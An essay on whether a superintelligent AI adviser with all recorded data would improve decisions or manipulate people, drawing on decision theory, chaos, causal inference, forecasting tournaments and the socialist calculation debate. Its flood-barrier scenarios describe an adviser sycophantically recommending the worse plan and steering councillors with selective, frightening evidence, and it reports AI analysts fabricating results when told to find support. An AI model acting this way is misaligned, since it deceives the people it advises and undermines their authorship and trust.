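# Would a superintelligent adviser with access to all data guide people to better decisions or manipulate them?

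## The claim and the argument for it

A superintelligent adviser is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any person, that would use everything anyone has ever recorded to answer questions and recommend choices to individuals and governments. Philosophers and AI researchers have debated the idea since at least the early 2000s, and much of the debate is about how the advice would affect the people who took it. Supporters expect people to use resources better and make better long-term choices, because the adviser would see consequences that they miss. Critics doubt this because the adviser might manipulate people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. They also argue that even correct guidance might be paternalistic, interfering with people's choices for their own good and without their consent, and that nobody might be able to confirm the adviser's conclusions.

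### The basic terms

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it in much the same way. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect. The fields Bostrom listed in 2003 include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. An adviser that meets the definition would therefore be better than any diplomat or salesman at understanding and influencing people, whatever its aims.

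Unrestricted data access means access to everything on record, including private material such as medical files, messages, bank transactions and secret state archives. It does not cover what nobody wrote down or measured, the future, or what would have happened if people had acted differently. For example, a hospital's files show how patients fared after an operation, but not how the same patients would have fared without it.

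Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it serves intend or need. What people intend can differ from what they need, as when a patient asks a doctor for antibiotics to treat a virus. Alignment is also separate from ability. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in either a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity or one whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips.

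In the claim that an adviser would reliably guide people to better decisions, "reliably" has to mean nearly always, including on rare questions where the stakes are high. Suppose an adviser answers 100,000 questions a year and gets ten of them wrong. It is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but if the ten include whether to go to war, most people would not call its guidance reliable.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

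In the 2014 book, Bostrom sorted the forms that a powerful AI might take into what he called castes. Katja Grace (2014) described the main ones in *Superintelligence 15*, a summary for an online reading group. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, pursuing objectives that may be very long-term. In a drought, an oracle would tell a government how to ration water, a genie would run the rationing when ordered to, and a sovereign would monitor the reservoirs and step in when it saw fit.

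The adviser is a kind of oracle. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page describes a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, who worked from a draft by Daniel Dewey. A "predictor" takes in data and outputs probabilities for future data, while an "advisor" works out what we ought to do. That requires some view of what is good, so the page treats building a safe advisor as no easier than solving the whole problem of giving a machine human values.

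An oracle still looks like the safest caste, because a person comes between its answer and any action. According to the same page, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied at length how to confine and control oracles, and cautiously concluded that they are probably safer than AI systems left free to act. How much protection the person provides depends on what they do with the answer. If a cabinet put every important question to the adviser and carried out every answer, the answers would determine what the country builds, whom it taxes and which treaties it signs, exactly as orders from the system would, even though ministers still signed the papers.

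Bostrom's own view of the castes supports this argument. As Grace summarised it, each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in how people try to control them and hardly at all in what they could ultimately bring about. She added that if people had to understand each decision fully before approving it, things could go very slowly, and closely supervised systems might lose out to more autonomous ones. That pressure gives a busy government a reason to approve advice without reading it closely. Advice would still differ from outright rule because people choose which questions to ask and can stop asking. Both differences would presumably shrink if the adviser also suggested the questions, or if a generation grew up with no practice in deciding without it.

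None of this requires bad intentions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has expressed worry about young people who rely on the chatbot for life-altering decisions. Even if its advice were far better than any human therapist's, he said in remarks reported by News From The States, people collectively deciding to live the way an AI tells them "feels bad and dangerous". Bostrom noted that someone might also misuse an oracle that works exactly as its makers intended. If a whole country obeys an oracle, whoever frames its questions has great power.

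### The case for the adviser

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains perhaps the shortest statement of the case. A superintelligence by definition does intellectual work better than people do, and that work includes figuring out which policies lead to which results and which means best serve a given aim. Bostrom extended the argument to ethics, claiming that a superintelligence would also answer moral questions more accurately, to the extent that they have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. People could then leave many investigations and decisions to it.

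He also replied to the worry that people do not know what to ask for. If they were unsure how to value some outcome, they could ask the system to estimate how they would value it after thinking about it for a very long time, with more memory and intelligence than they have. If they had worded a request badly, the system could help establish what they meant, since it would be best able to spot the bad wording.

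Intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and Bostrom held that the choice of the system's top goal is of the utmost importance. But he argued that a system given a good goal would keep it. A system with a clear top goal X judges every option by how well it serves X, including the option of rewriting its own goals. Changing its top goal to Y would normally make X less likely, so the system would decline to do so. He compared this with friendship, saying that someone who sets out to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. The argument applies only to systems with a definite top goal, which Bostrom took as a reason to build them that way. He expected such a system to solve, or help to solve, almost any problem he could think of, including disease, poverty and the danger of wars fought with advanced nanotechnology.

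MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, started from the need for superintelligent advice. They put the yearly growth of human research effort at under 5 per cent and estimated that the total cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times faster. Once the two are of similar size, they argued, AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, but human deliberation would not speed up as much. They imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. On that timetable, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

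MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed advice from very capable AI systems as one of their remedies. They said AI social scientists could anticipate the effects of a policy before a government committed to it, and so prevent disastrous miscalculations. AI policy advisers could draft more effective and humane regulations and identify old ones to repeal. Well-curated AI advice could improve on unaided human judgement even in politics and ethics, which they called "augmented and automated wisdom". Such systems could also check arguments and point out attempts at manipulation, including by other AI systems, without losing patience as people do when they argue online.

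MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that a system could earn people's trust through its track record. It could publish forecasts that events later confirm or refute, and it could answer hard questions in fields such as mathematics, where people can verify the result. That trust might carry over to subjects where checking is harder. They also sketched a way to train a forecaster on historical data in chronological order. After learning from everything up to 2015, it would predict 2016, then train on what happened that year before predicting the next. They conceded that this method might prove difficult and ineffective. They also expected market pressure to help, assuming that users who can choose freely among models will prefer honest and reliable ones.

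They thought the effect of AI on human reasoning would probably be good overall, but mixed. The main thesis of their paper is that people cannot leave every problem to an aligned superintelligence. They thought much depends on the adviser's character. It might confirm whatever its user already believes, which AI researchers call sycophancy, or it might press the user to think again. It might help a politician advance a narrow self-interest, or it might help only with aims that serve other people too. Access also matters, because if only a few company heads or officials had superintelligent advice, they would be very hard to hold to account. Decision-makers might also ignore good advice. Governments can already consult impartial experts, they observed, yet officials choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology.

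### Five premises

Put together, these considerations amount to an argument with five premises.

1. The adviser would know better than people what follows from each choice.
2. There is a standard of a better decision that it could apply.
3. It would aim at that standard and at nothing else.
4. People who took its advice would decide better and remain the authors of their decisions.
5. People could tell whether premises 1 to 4 hold.

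If all five are true, the adviser would reliably guide people to better decisions, and it would do so without manipulating them.

Premise 1 concerns facts and forecasts, and Bostrom's remark about policies and their results falls under it. Premise 2 is about value. One candidate for the standard is informed preference, meaning what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Bostrom's suggestion that people ask how they would have judged after long reflection is a version of this. The adviser's aims need a separate premise because someone can accept that a good standard exists and still doubt that a given machine pursues it. Premise 4 covers both whether a person decides better, which depends on the results, and whether they remain the author of the decision, which depends on how they reached it. Remaining the author requires at least that they could have examined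 the reasons and rejected them. The track record that MacAskill and Moorhouse described is an attempt to establish premise 5.

The argument depends on all five premises being true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be about 59 per cent. They are surely not independent, so the figure only illustrates how doubts accumulate.

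### A flood barrier or relocation

For example, a low-lying coastal city might have to choose between building a flood barrier and moving its two lowest districts inland. The council asks the adviser, which recommends moving. If all five premises hold, the adviser has made a sound forecast for both plans, compared them by a standard worth using, and had no other purpose in recommending the move. The councillors can follow its reasons and could reject them, and they have grounds for trusting it.

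Now suppose the adviser lacks only the knowledge. It means well and applies the right standard, but it misjudges how many residents will accept the offer of a new home, because nobody has ever made them such an offer and no record shows how they would respond. Half of them stay, so the city has paid for a new district inland and still has thousands of people living below the flood line. A lucky guess might have saved the plan, but the city couldn't rely on the adviser to guess correctly.

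The forecasts could also be perfect while the standard for judging the outcomes is missing. The barrier would keep a two-hundred-year-old neighbourhood together for another sixty years. Relocation would break it up now but spare the residents' grandchildren a worse upheaval later. If nothing makes one of these outcomes better than the other, "the better decision" does not refer to anything, and the recommendation only reflects the weights the adviser used.

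The adviser might also know which plan is better and recommend the other one. Perhaps its developers trained it to win its users' approval, and it has worked out that this council would like to be remembered for building a barrier. The councillors would then receive an expert, well-documented report in favour of the worse plan.

Either half of premise 4 can fail. The advice may be right, but the council may misread or distrust it and vote for the barrier anyway, so the decision is no better than it would have been without an adviser. Or the council may vote for relocation because the adviser showed each member the pictures most likely to frighten that member and left out the strongest points in the barrier's favour. The city then gets the better plan, but the adviser has steered the councillors to it, so they have hardly chosen it themselves.

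Finally, suppose the adviser has the knowledge, the standard and the right aim, and its advice would leave the decision to the council, but the councillors have no way to tell that any of this is true. A rival company offers them a second adviser, just as fluent, which recommends the barrier. The two look alike to the councillors, who can pick one on faith or ignore both. If they happen to follow the good one, they will have been lucky, without having had good reason to rely on it.

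## What complete data would let an adviser predict

A theorem supports Premise 1, that the adviser would know better than people what follows from each choice. By this theorem, a rational person who decides alone never lowers their expected payoff by looking at free evidence before choosing. Philosophers usually credit the result to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had worked it out decades earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, drew attention to another forerunner, a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

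### What information is worth

In the coastal city example, the council does not know how many residents would accept a new home inland. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that most would move and a 40 per cent chance that half would stay. On some scale of public benefit, relocation is worth 100 points if most people move and 20 if half stay, while the barrier is worth 60 either way. The expected value of relocation is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, so without further information the council should relocate.

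Now suppose the adviser could tell the council for certain how the residents would respond. The council would relocate if most people were going to move, and get 100. Otherwise it would build the barrier and get 60. Before hearing the answer, it can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, so the answer is worth 84 − 68 = 16 points. In general:

value of perfect information = E[max u] − max E[u]

Here u is the payoff of an action, and E is the average over everything that might be true, weighted by probability. In the first term, the person learns the truth and then picks the best action. In the second, they pick the action with the highest average payoff without learning the truth.

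Imperfect information is worth less. A survey that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time would raise the council's expected payoff to 76, so it is worth 8 points. Even an adviser with all the data adds value only where the data could change the choice. If the barrier were worth only 10 points, for example, the council would relocate whatever it learned, so even perfect information would be worth nothing.

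*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026), a machine-learning paper, contains a recent version of the short proof. Someone who receives information can always ignore it and take the action they would have taken anyway, which leaves their expected result unchanged. Choosing the best action for each possible answer must therefore do at least as well on average.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s, which *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates. One source of data is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first. Every rational decision-maker, whatever their aims and prior beliefs, then does at least as well with the first source. By this test, all the records are more informative than some of them, because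 the adviser could ignore the rest. The test does not rank the records above what people know but never wrote down. A housing officer who has worked in the low districts for twenty years may know which families will refuse to leave, and that knowledge is not a noisy copy of anything in the records. The adviser could therefore know far more than the officer and still lack the fact on which the decision depends.

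The theorem also has conditions, and the post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that its conclusion is false without them. Good's proof assumes that getting the evidence does not itself change the outcome. A survey that asks people whether they would abandon their homes might frighten some of them into selling, and a public forecast can bring about what it predicts. The person must also understand how the evidence reached them. This condition fails if an adviser passes on only the evidence that favours one option.

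People must also use the evidence well. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that when decision-makers follow a fixed rule of their own, more informative data can hurt them if and only if their expected loss under that rule, plotted against their beliefs, is not concave. In that case, data that moves them from one belief to either of two more extreme ones can raise their average loss.

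For example, suppose the council will relocate only if the chance that most residents would move is at least 60 per cent. It reads a small study that is equally likely to lower this chance to 55 per cent or raise it to 65. At 55 per cent, relocation is still the better plan, with 64 points against 60 for the barrier, but the cautious council builds the barrier. At 65 per cent, it relocates and expects 72 points. Its average is therefore 66, compared with 68 if it had never seen the study. An ideal council would relocate in both cases and still average 68.

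Better predictions can leave people worse off when they aren't deciding alone. Suppose every household pays into a flood insurance fund because nobody knows whose street will flood. If a perfect forecast shows which streets will flood, insurers will refuse to cover those households and everyone else will stop paying, so the households can no longer share the risk.

So the theorem supports giving a competent decision-maker more evidence. It doesn't establish how much of the future anyone could predict from that evidence, which varies by subject.

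### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error passes some fixed size. If the adviser measures the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely, its initial error is a thousand times smaller. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast stays useful for only about 20 days longer. A millionfold improvement in precision would extend it by about 40 days instead of 20. In the real atmosphere the gains are smaller, because very small errors grow faster than large ones.

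In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argued that chaos puts a low limit on some abilities. They considered a system with unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Whatever limits that system must also limit any superintelligence that someone could build. Atmospheric simulations have steadily improved at short-range forecasts, but after about ten days they are less accurate than historical averages for the same place. Better instruments would help for a while, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it to visible size surprisingly fast.

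Heninger and Johnson accepted that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they cannot predict its course. To choose the height of a barrier, the council needs to know how often large surges will come. That is much easier to predict than whether a storm will strike on a given day in 2060, which nobody could tell the council. Statistical predictions can also fail if the statistics themselves shift unpredictably, or if the system can settle into several different patterns depending on how it starts.

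Commenters on the post thought it proved little about what a superintelligence could achieve. One wrote that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, without predicting its whole path. Another pointed out that a sensible person would ask an oracle for a plan that works without predicting the unpredictable, such as a barrier with foundations strong enough for the city to raise it later. Some went further and argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment has large effects.

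However, steering needs repeated contact with the system, as others in the same discussion replied. The errors start growing again as soon as the pushes stop, and other people may be pushing the system the other way. An adviser that only answers questions can respond to changing conditions only if people keep reporting to it and acting on its answers, so the more a plan depends on steering, the closer the adviser comes to running the plan.

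### Causation and the kidney stones

Advice requires a forecast of what would happen if someone acted differently, which is different from a forecast of what will happen. Records of past choices can be badly misleading about the effects of acting differently. The standard example is a 1986 study in the *British Medical Journal* by C. R. Charig and colleagues, which compared kidney stone treatments using results for 350 patients who had open surgery and 350 who had a keyhole procedure.

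| Stones | Open surgery: successes | Keyhole procedure: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened here because doctors mostly used open surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat by any method. Three-quarters of the open surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the keyhole patients. Stone size is a confounder, meaning that it influences both which treatment a patient gets and how well the patient does.

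An analyst who knows the stone sizes can correct for this. Of the 700 patients, 51 per cent had small stones and 49 per cent had large ones. If everyone had received open surgery, with the same success rate in each group as the patients who actually had it, the overall success rate would have been 0.51 × 93.1 + 0.49 × 73.0, or about 83 per cent. The same calculation for the keyhole procedure gives about 78 per cent, so the two results are almost exactly the reverse of the uncorrected overall figures.

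The extra data helped here, since a hospital that recorded only treatments and results would have drawn the wrong conclusion. But knowing more variables doesn't settle which of them to correct for. That depends on what causes what, so two identical tables can call for opposite advice. Suppose the same numbers came from a trial that randomly assigned patients to two drugs, and the rows separated patients with low blood pressure after treatment from those with high. If the drugs worked partly by changing blood pressure, splitting the patients by it would hide that part of the effect. The totals would then be the better guide, and the better drug would be the other one.

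An adviser with all the records would usually know that the doctors measured the stones before they operated, and it would know a great deal of medicine. It would still have trouble accounting for causes that nobody recorded, such as a surgeon's impression that a patient looked too frail for an operation.

New experiments can solve this problem. If a coin decides who gets which treatment, the surgeon's impressions can't influence the choice, and any difference between the groups before treatment is due to chance. A superintelligent adviser could presumably design better trials than people do and identify the ones worth running. People would have to agree to take part, though, and a trial is impossible for many large decisions, such as relocating the city's low districts, which can be done only once.

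The same difficulty arises in elections. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) considers whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would harm the American economy. A forecaster might correctly predict that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if Democrats win. But this may be because an already bad economy turns voters against a Republican president and continues into 2027. In that case, the forecast gives voters no reason to prefer either party.

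Forecasting researchers gave the blog's author a partial solution. An AI system could forecast the result for every combination of relevant conditions, including the state of the economy before the vote, and then compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also depends on including the right conditions, which is the problem the kidney-stone table illustrates.

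### How predictable a life is

People would presumably ask the adviser about their own lives, including what will happen to their children, jobs and health. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), better known as the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how much a detailed record of a family's past helps answer such questions. They used a study that had followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child around 2000, with further interviews when the child was one, three, five and nine. The data included almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families.

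The organisers gave teams of researchers all the data up to age nine, together with six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results they had not seen. They could use any method, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

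The organisers scored the predictions with a version of R². A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best machine-learning models were only slightly more accurate than a simple benchmark that the organisers built from four variables. Three of these described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured at age nine. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and the teams tended to mispredict the same families.

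A defender of premise 1 can answer that the teams had only a survey of a few thousand families, whereas the adviser would have everyone's complete records. Germans Savcisens and colleagues came closer to that in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2024). They used Danish state registers, which cover about six million people and log health contacts, jobs, incomes and addresses by date. They trained a model on these sequences much as developers train a language model on sentences, then used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In a test group in which about half had died, the model was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, and it did better than the other methods they tried. That is still far from the near certainty that "reliably" requires, even though medical records bear more directly on early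 death than on most other outcomes.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues looked for the reasons in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study at length and divided prediction error into two parts. Learning error comes from having too few cases or too crude a model, and an adviser with more data and intelligence could shrink it. Irreducible error remains even for the best possible model of the available variables. Some of it comes from events after the last interview, and some from things the survey never measured. They concluded that researchers should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

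Unrestricted data access would turn some of this irreducible error into learning error, because a family's messages and bank transactions contain much that a survey misses. But the data would not include events that haven't happened yet. Heninger and Johnson also thought it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. They added that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone.

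The challenge casts much more doubt on advice to individuals than on advice to governments. An insurer can price ten thousand policies well without knowing whose house will burn down. Similarly, the council needs to know only what share of residents will move. But a fifteen-year-old who asks whether to leave school wants to know about their own life, and an honest adviser would often have to give them a wide range of possible outcomes.

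### Many analysts, one dataset

The same data can support different conclusions, because analysts have to decide which cases to exclude, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. In an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

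Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI systems. They used the football data, data from a trial of AI tools for programmers, and American election surveys to test, in the last case, whether television news ties people's policy views more closely to their ideology. Four language models analysed each dataset many times, making 4,946 runs in all. In each run, the model was given a hypothesis and an exact quantity to estimate, and it chose everything else. A separate AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results or faulty methods, passing about 67 per cent.

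The surviving analyses still gave widely different results. On the television question, some estimates of the effect were above zero and others were below it. The researchers traced the differences to ordinary choices, such as how many other factors to adjust for and whether to pool surveys from different years.

The conclusions also depended on the instructions. Bertran and colleagues gave the models one of five personas, ranging from an analyst who suspects that the hypothesis is false to one ordered to maximise the evidence for it by any means. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 percentage points on the television data and by 66 on the programming data. Most of the shift came from telling the model to search for support, while describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected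 more than half of the runs under such orders, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

A superintelligence would make fewer blunders than the models in this study, which were well behind the best of late 2026, but blunders do not explain why the runs that passed reached different answers. Those runs used methods that a competent reviewer would accept, and greater intelligence does not obviously make one of those methods right. If the adviser reported a single figure for how many residents would move, the council would not see how much of it came from choices that another good analyst would have made differently.

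An adviser could deal with this by running thousands of defensible analyses and reporting the whole range of results, which Bertran and colleagues recommended as standard practice. They also found that clear instructions can narrow the range. When they gave the models the documented method of one human team from the football experiment and allowed justified departures from it, the estimates clustered around that team's original result. This agreement shows that others can reproduce the result from the stated method, but not that the method suits the question.

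### How well AI systems forecast now

Forecasting tournaments offer some direct evidence about premise 1, because they compare present AI systems with human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants predicted such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The win does not prove that AI has overtaken the top forecasters, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

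Metaculus makes a stricter comparison in a separate series of tournaments. It pays ten professional forecasters to answer the same questions as the AI systems, and it hides their answers so that the systems cannot copy them. It then combines each side's forecasts and scores the two teams against each other. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in the spring of 2026.

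In the summer of 2026 it scored −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. When Wilson ranked people and machines together, individual Pros still held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

Researchers have also compared AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute last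 collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warned that its statistical method for comparing them with later AI predictions becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputed the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams that discuss and revise. AI systems might also be copying market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

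Dominus (2026) compared the scores with those prices. Of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse on market questions than the market price available to them. None, including the superforecasters' median, beat the price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. If the adviser only repeated the market price, a government could look it up itself. Copying explains the Metaculus results less well, because the AI systems there could not see the Pros' forecasts and many of the questions had no obvious market.

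The gains come partly from how much a system can read, which unrestricted data access would increase. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen wrote that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He had come to think that people often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do. If he is right, a system that reads faster and has more to read should keep improving until it is limited by chaos and missing records.

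Most tournament questions are about what will happen, however, while premise 1 is about what would follow from each choice. Astral Codex Ten reported that AI systems did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Experts the blog's author consulted in 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute has begun studying the problem with Freeciv, a civilisation-building strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real country. Freeciv is far simpler than a country, so good results there would be only a first indication that AI can predict the effects of real decisions.

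The tournaments also cover much shorter periods than the sixty years the city's barrier would have to last. Questions in the Metaculus Cup run for at most about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better over periods of years. Nobody has tested this rigorously, because competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough.

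## Allocating resources and planning for the long term

Supporters expect the adviser to make better use of resources, which is a bigger task than forecasting the effects of one decision. Steel used for a flood barrier cannot also be used for a hospital, and the right amount for each depends on what everyone else could do with the steel. A planner therefore needs to know what resources exist, what people could make from them and how much people want the results, and must then find the best combination.

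In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that a planner with all the relevant information would allocate goods so that the rate at which one can replace another is the same in all their uses. Suppose a tonne of steel can replace two tonnes of timber in houses but only one in boats. If the boatbuilders give the housebuilders a tonne of steel for one and a half tonnes of timber, both come out ahead. Both can keep gaining from such swaps until the two rates match. Hayek called this a problem purely of logic and said society faces a different one, because no single mind ever has all the information.

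### The economic calculation debate

Hayek was joining an argument that Ludwig von Mises (1920) had started in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises imagined a state that owned every factory, machine and mine. People could still trade their rations, so consumer goods would have exchange rates, such as five cigarettes for a cigar. But nobody would buy or sell machines or coal, so these would have no prices. Officials would know that they preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 800, but not which way of producing it used the least of other resources. They might have to choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. Each project would need a long chain of intermediate goods, and without prices officials would have no common unit for adding them up.

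Mises accepted that prices leave things out. Someone calculating the profit from a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourism. He thought this did little harm, because people can judge directly how much they care about beauty or health, though they cannot do the same for thousands of intermediate products.

Critics of central planning, including Hayek, said that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy in balance. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find the solution by trial and error. It would announce a price for each good, then raise it if demand exceeded supply and lower it if supply exceeded demand. State managers would treat the prices as given and produce as cheaply as they could. After enough rounds the prices would settle, as Lange assumed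 they do in a market.

Hayek's 1945 paper shifted the argument from solving the equations to getting the facts that go into them. An economy depends heavily on what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is half idle or which ship has spare room. Official statistics lose these details because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. The details also change daily, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in to keep a factory running.

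Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge that only others have. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of users use less of it without being ordered to. They do not need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin, and perhaps only a handful of people do.

Lange returned to the subject in 1967, in *The Computer and the Market*. He now answered his old critics with "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, and a slow one whose adjustments cause booms and slumps. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and added that the actual market would still have to confirm the computer's forecasts for consumer goods.

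Faster computing does not resolve Hayek's question about where the data comes from. The debate contains three objections to central allocation, which apply to a superintelligent adviser to different degrees. The computation may be too large. The knowledge it needs may not exist yet, or may be tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot easily put it into words. People may also have reasons to give false information.

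### The size of the computation

In a foreword to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the economist Yuri Maltsev, who was hostile to central planning, wrote that the Soviet government set 22 million prices and more than 90 million work quotas. He repeated a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that planners would need 30,000 years, even with computers, to work out a complete and consistent plan for the following year.

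Computers and methods have improved since then. If doubling the inputs always doubles the output, the plan is a linear programme. With a method that Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984, the work grows at worst with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables. A plan with ten times as many goods might take about 3,000 times as much work, which may still be feasible. Yes-or-no decisions are harder. A government choosing among 100 possible projects has about 10³⁰ combinations to consider, and nobody knows a method that always finds the best one quickly.

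But a planner rarely needs the best combination. Lange pointed out that linear approximations are good enough for a very large number of problems, and a superintelligence would presumably find better methods than people have. So the size of the computation is a weak objection to the adviser, unless the economy becomes much more complicated as AI systems take over more of its work.

### Tacit knowledge and knowledge that does not exist yet

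Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning by turning knowledge that only local people had into data a central office can use, and by letting that office process much more data.

They modelled a business with a headquarters and N local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If headquarters directs several cafés together, a manager's extra effort produces λ times as much as it would if headquarters worked with that café alone. A manager working without headquarters gets only a fraction α of that single-café amount. Headquarters can keep track of K cafés at once. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when:

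λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can follow only 50 of them, coordination has to triple the value of extra effort before central ownership is certain to do better. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, coordination only has to multiply that value by about 1.5.

The formula applies only if managers can pass their knowledge on to others. If they cannot, local ownership is better in the model. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she can still profit from that knowledge if she falls out with headquarters.

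Brynjolfsson and Hitzig gave some evidence that central control spreads as information technology improves. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to dictate when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's head office decides what each store will stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40 per cent.

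However, these companies plan within a market, buying flour, trucks and labour at prices that depend on what many other buyers and sellers do. Mises similarly argued in 1920 that publicly owned firms could keep meaningful accounts only because a market economy surrounded them. Walmart's success therefore suggests that a central office can run a huge company, but not that a planner could do without prices.

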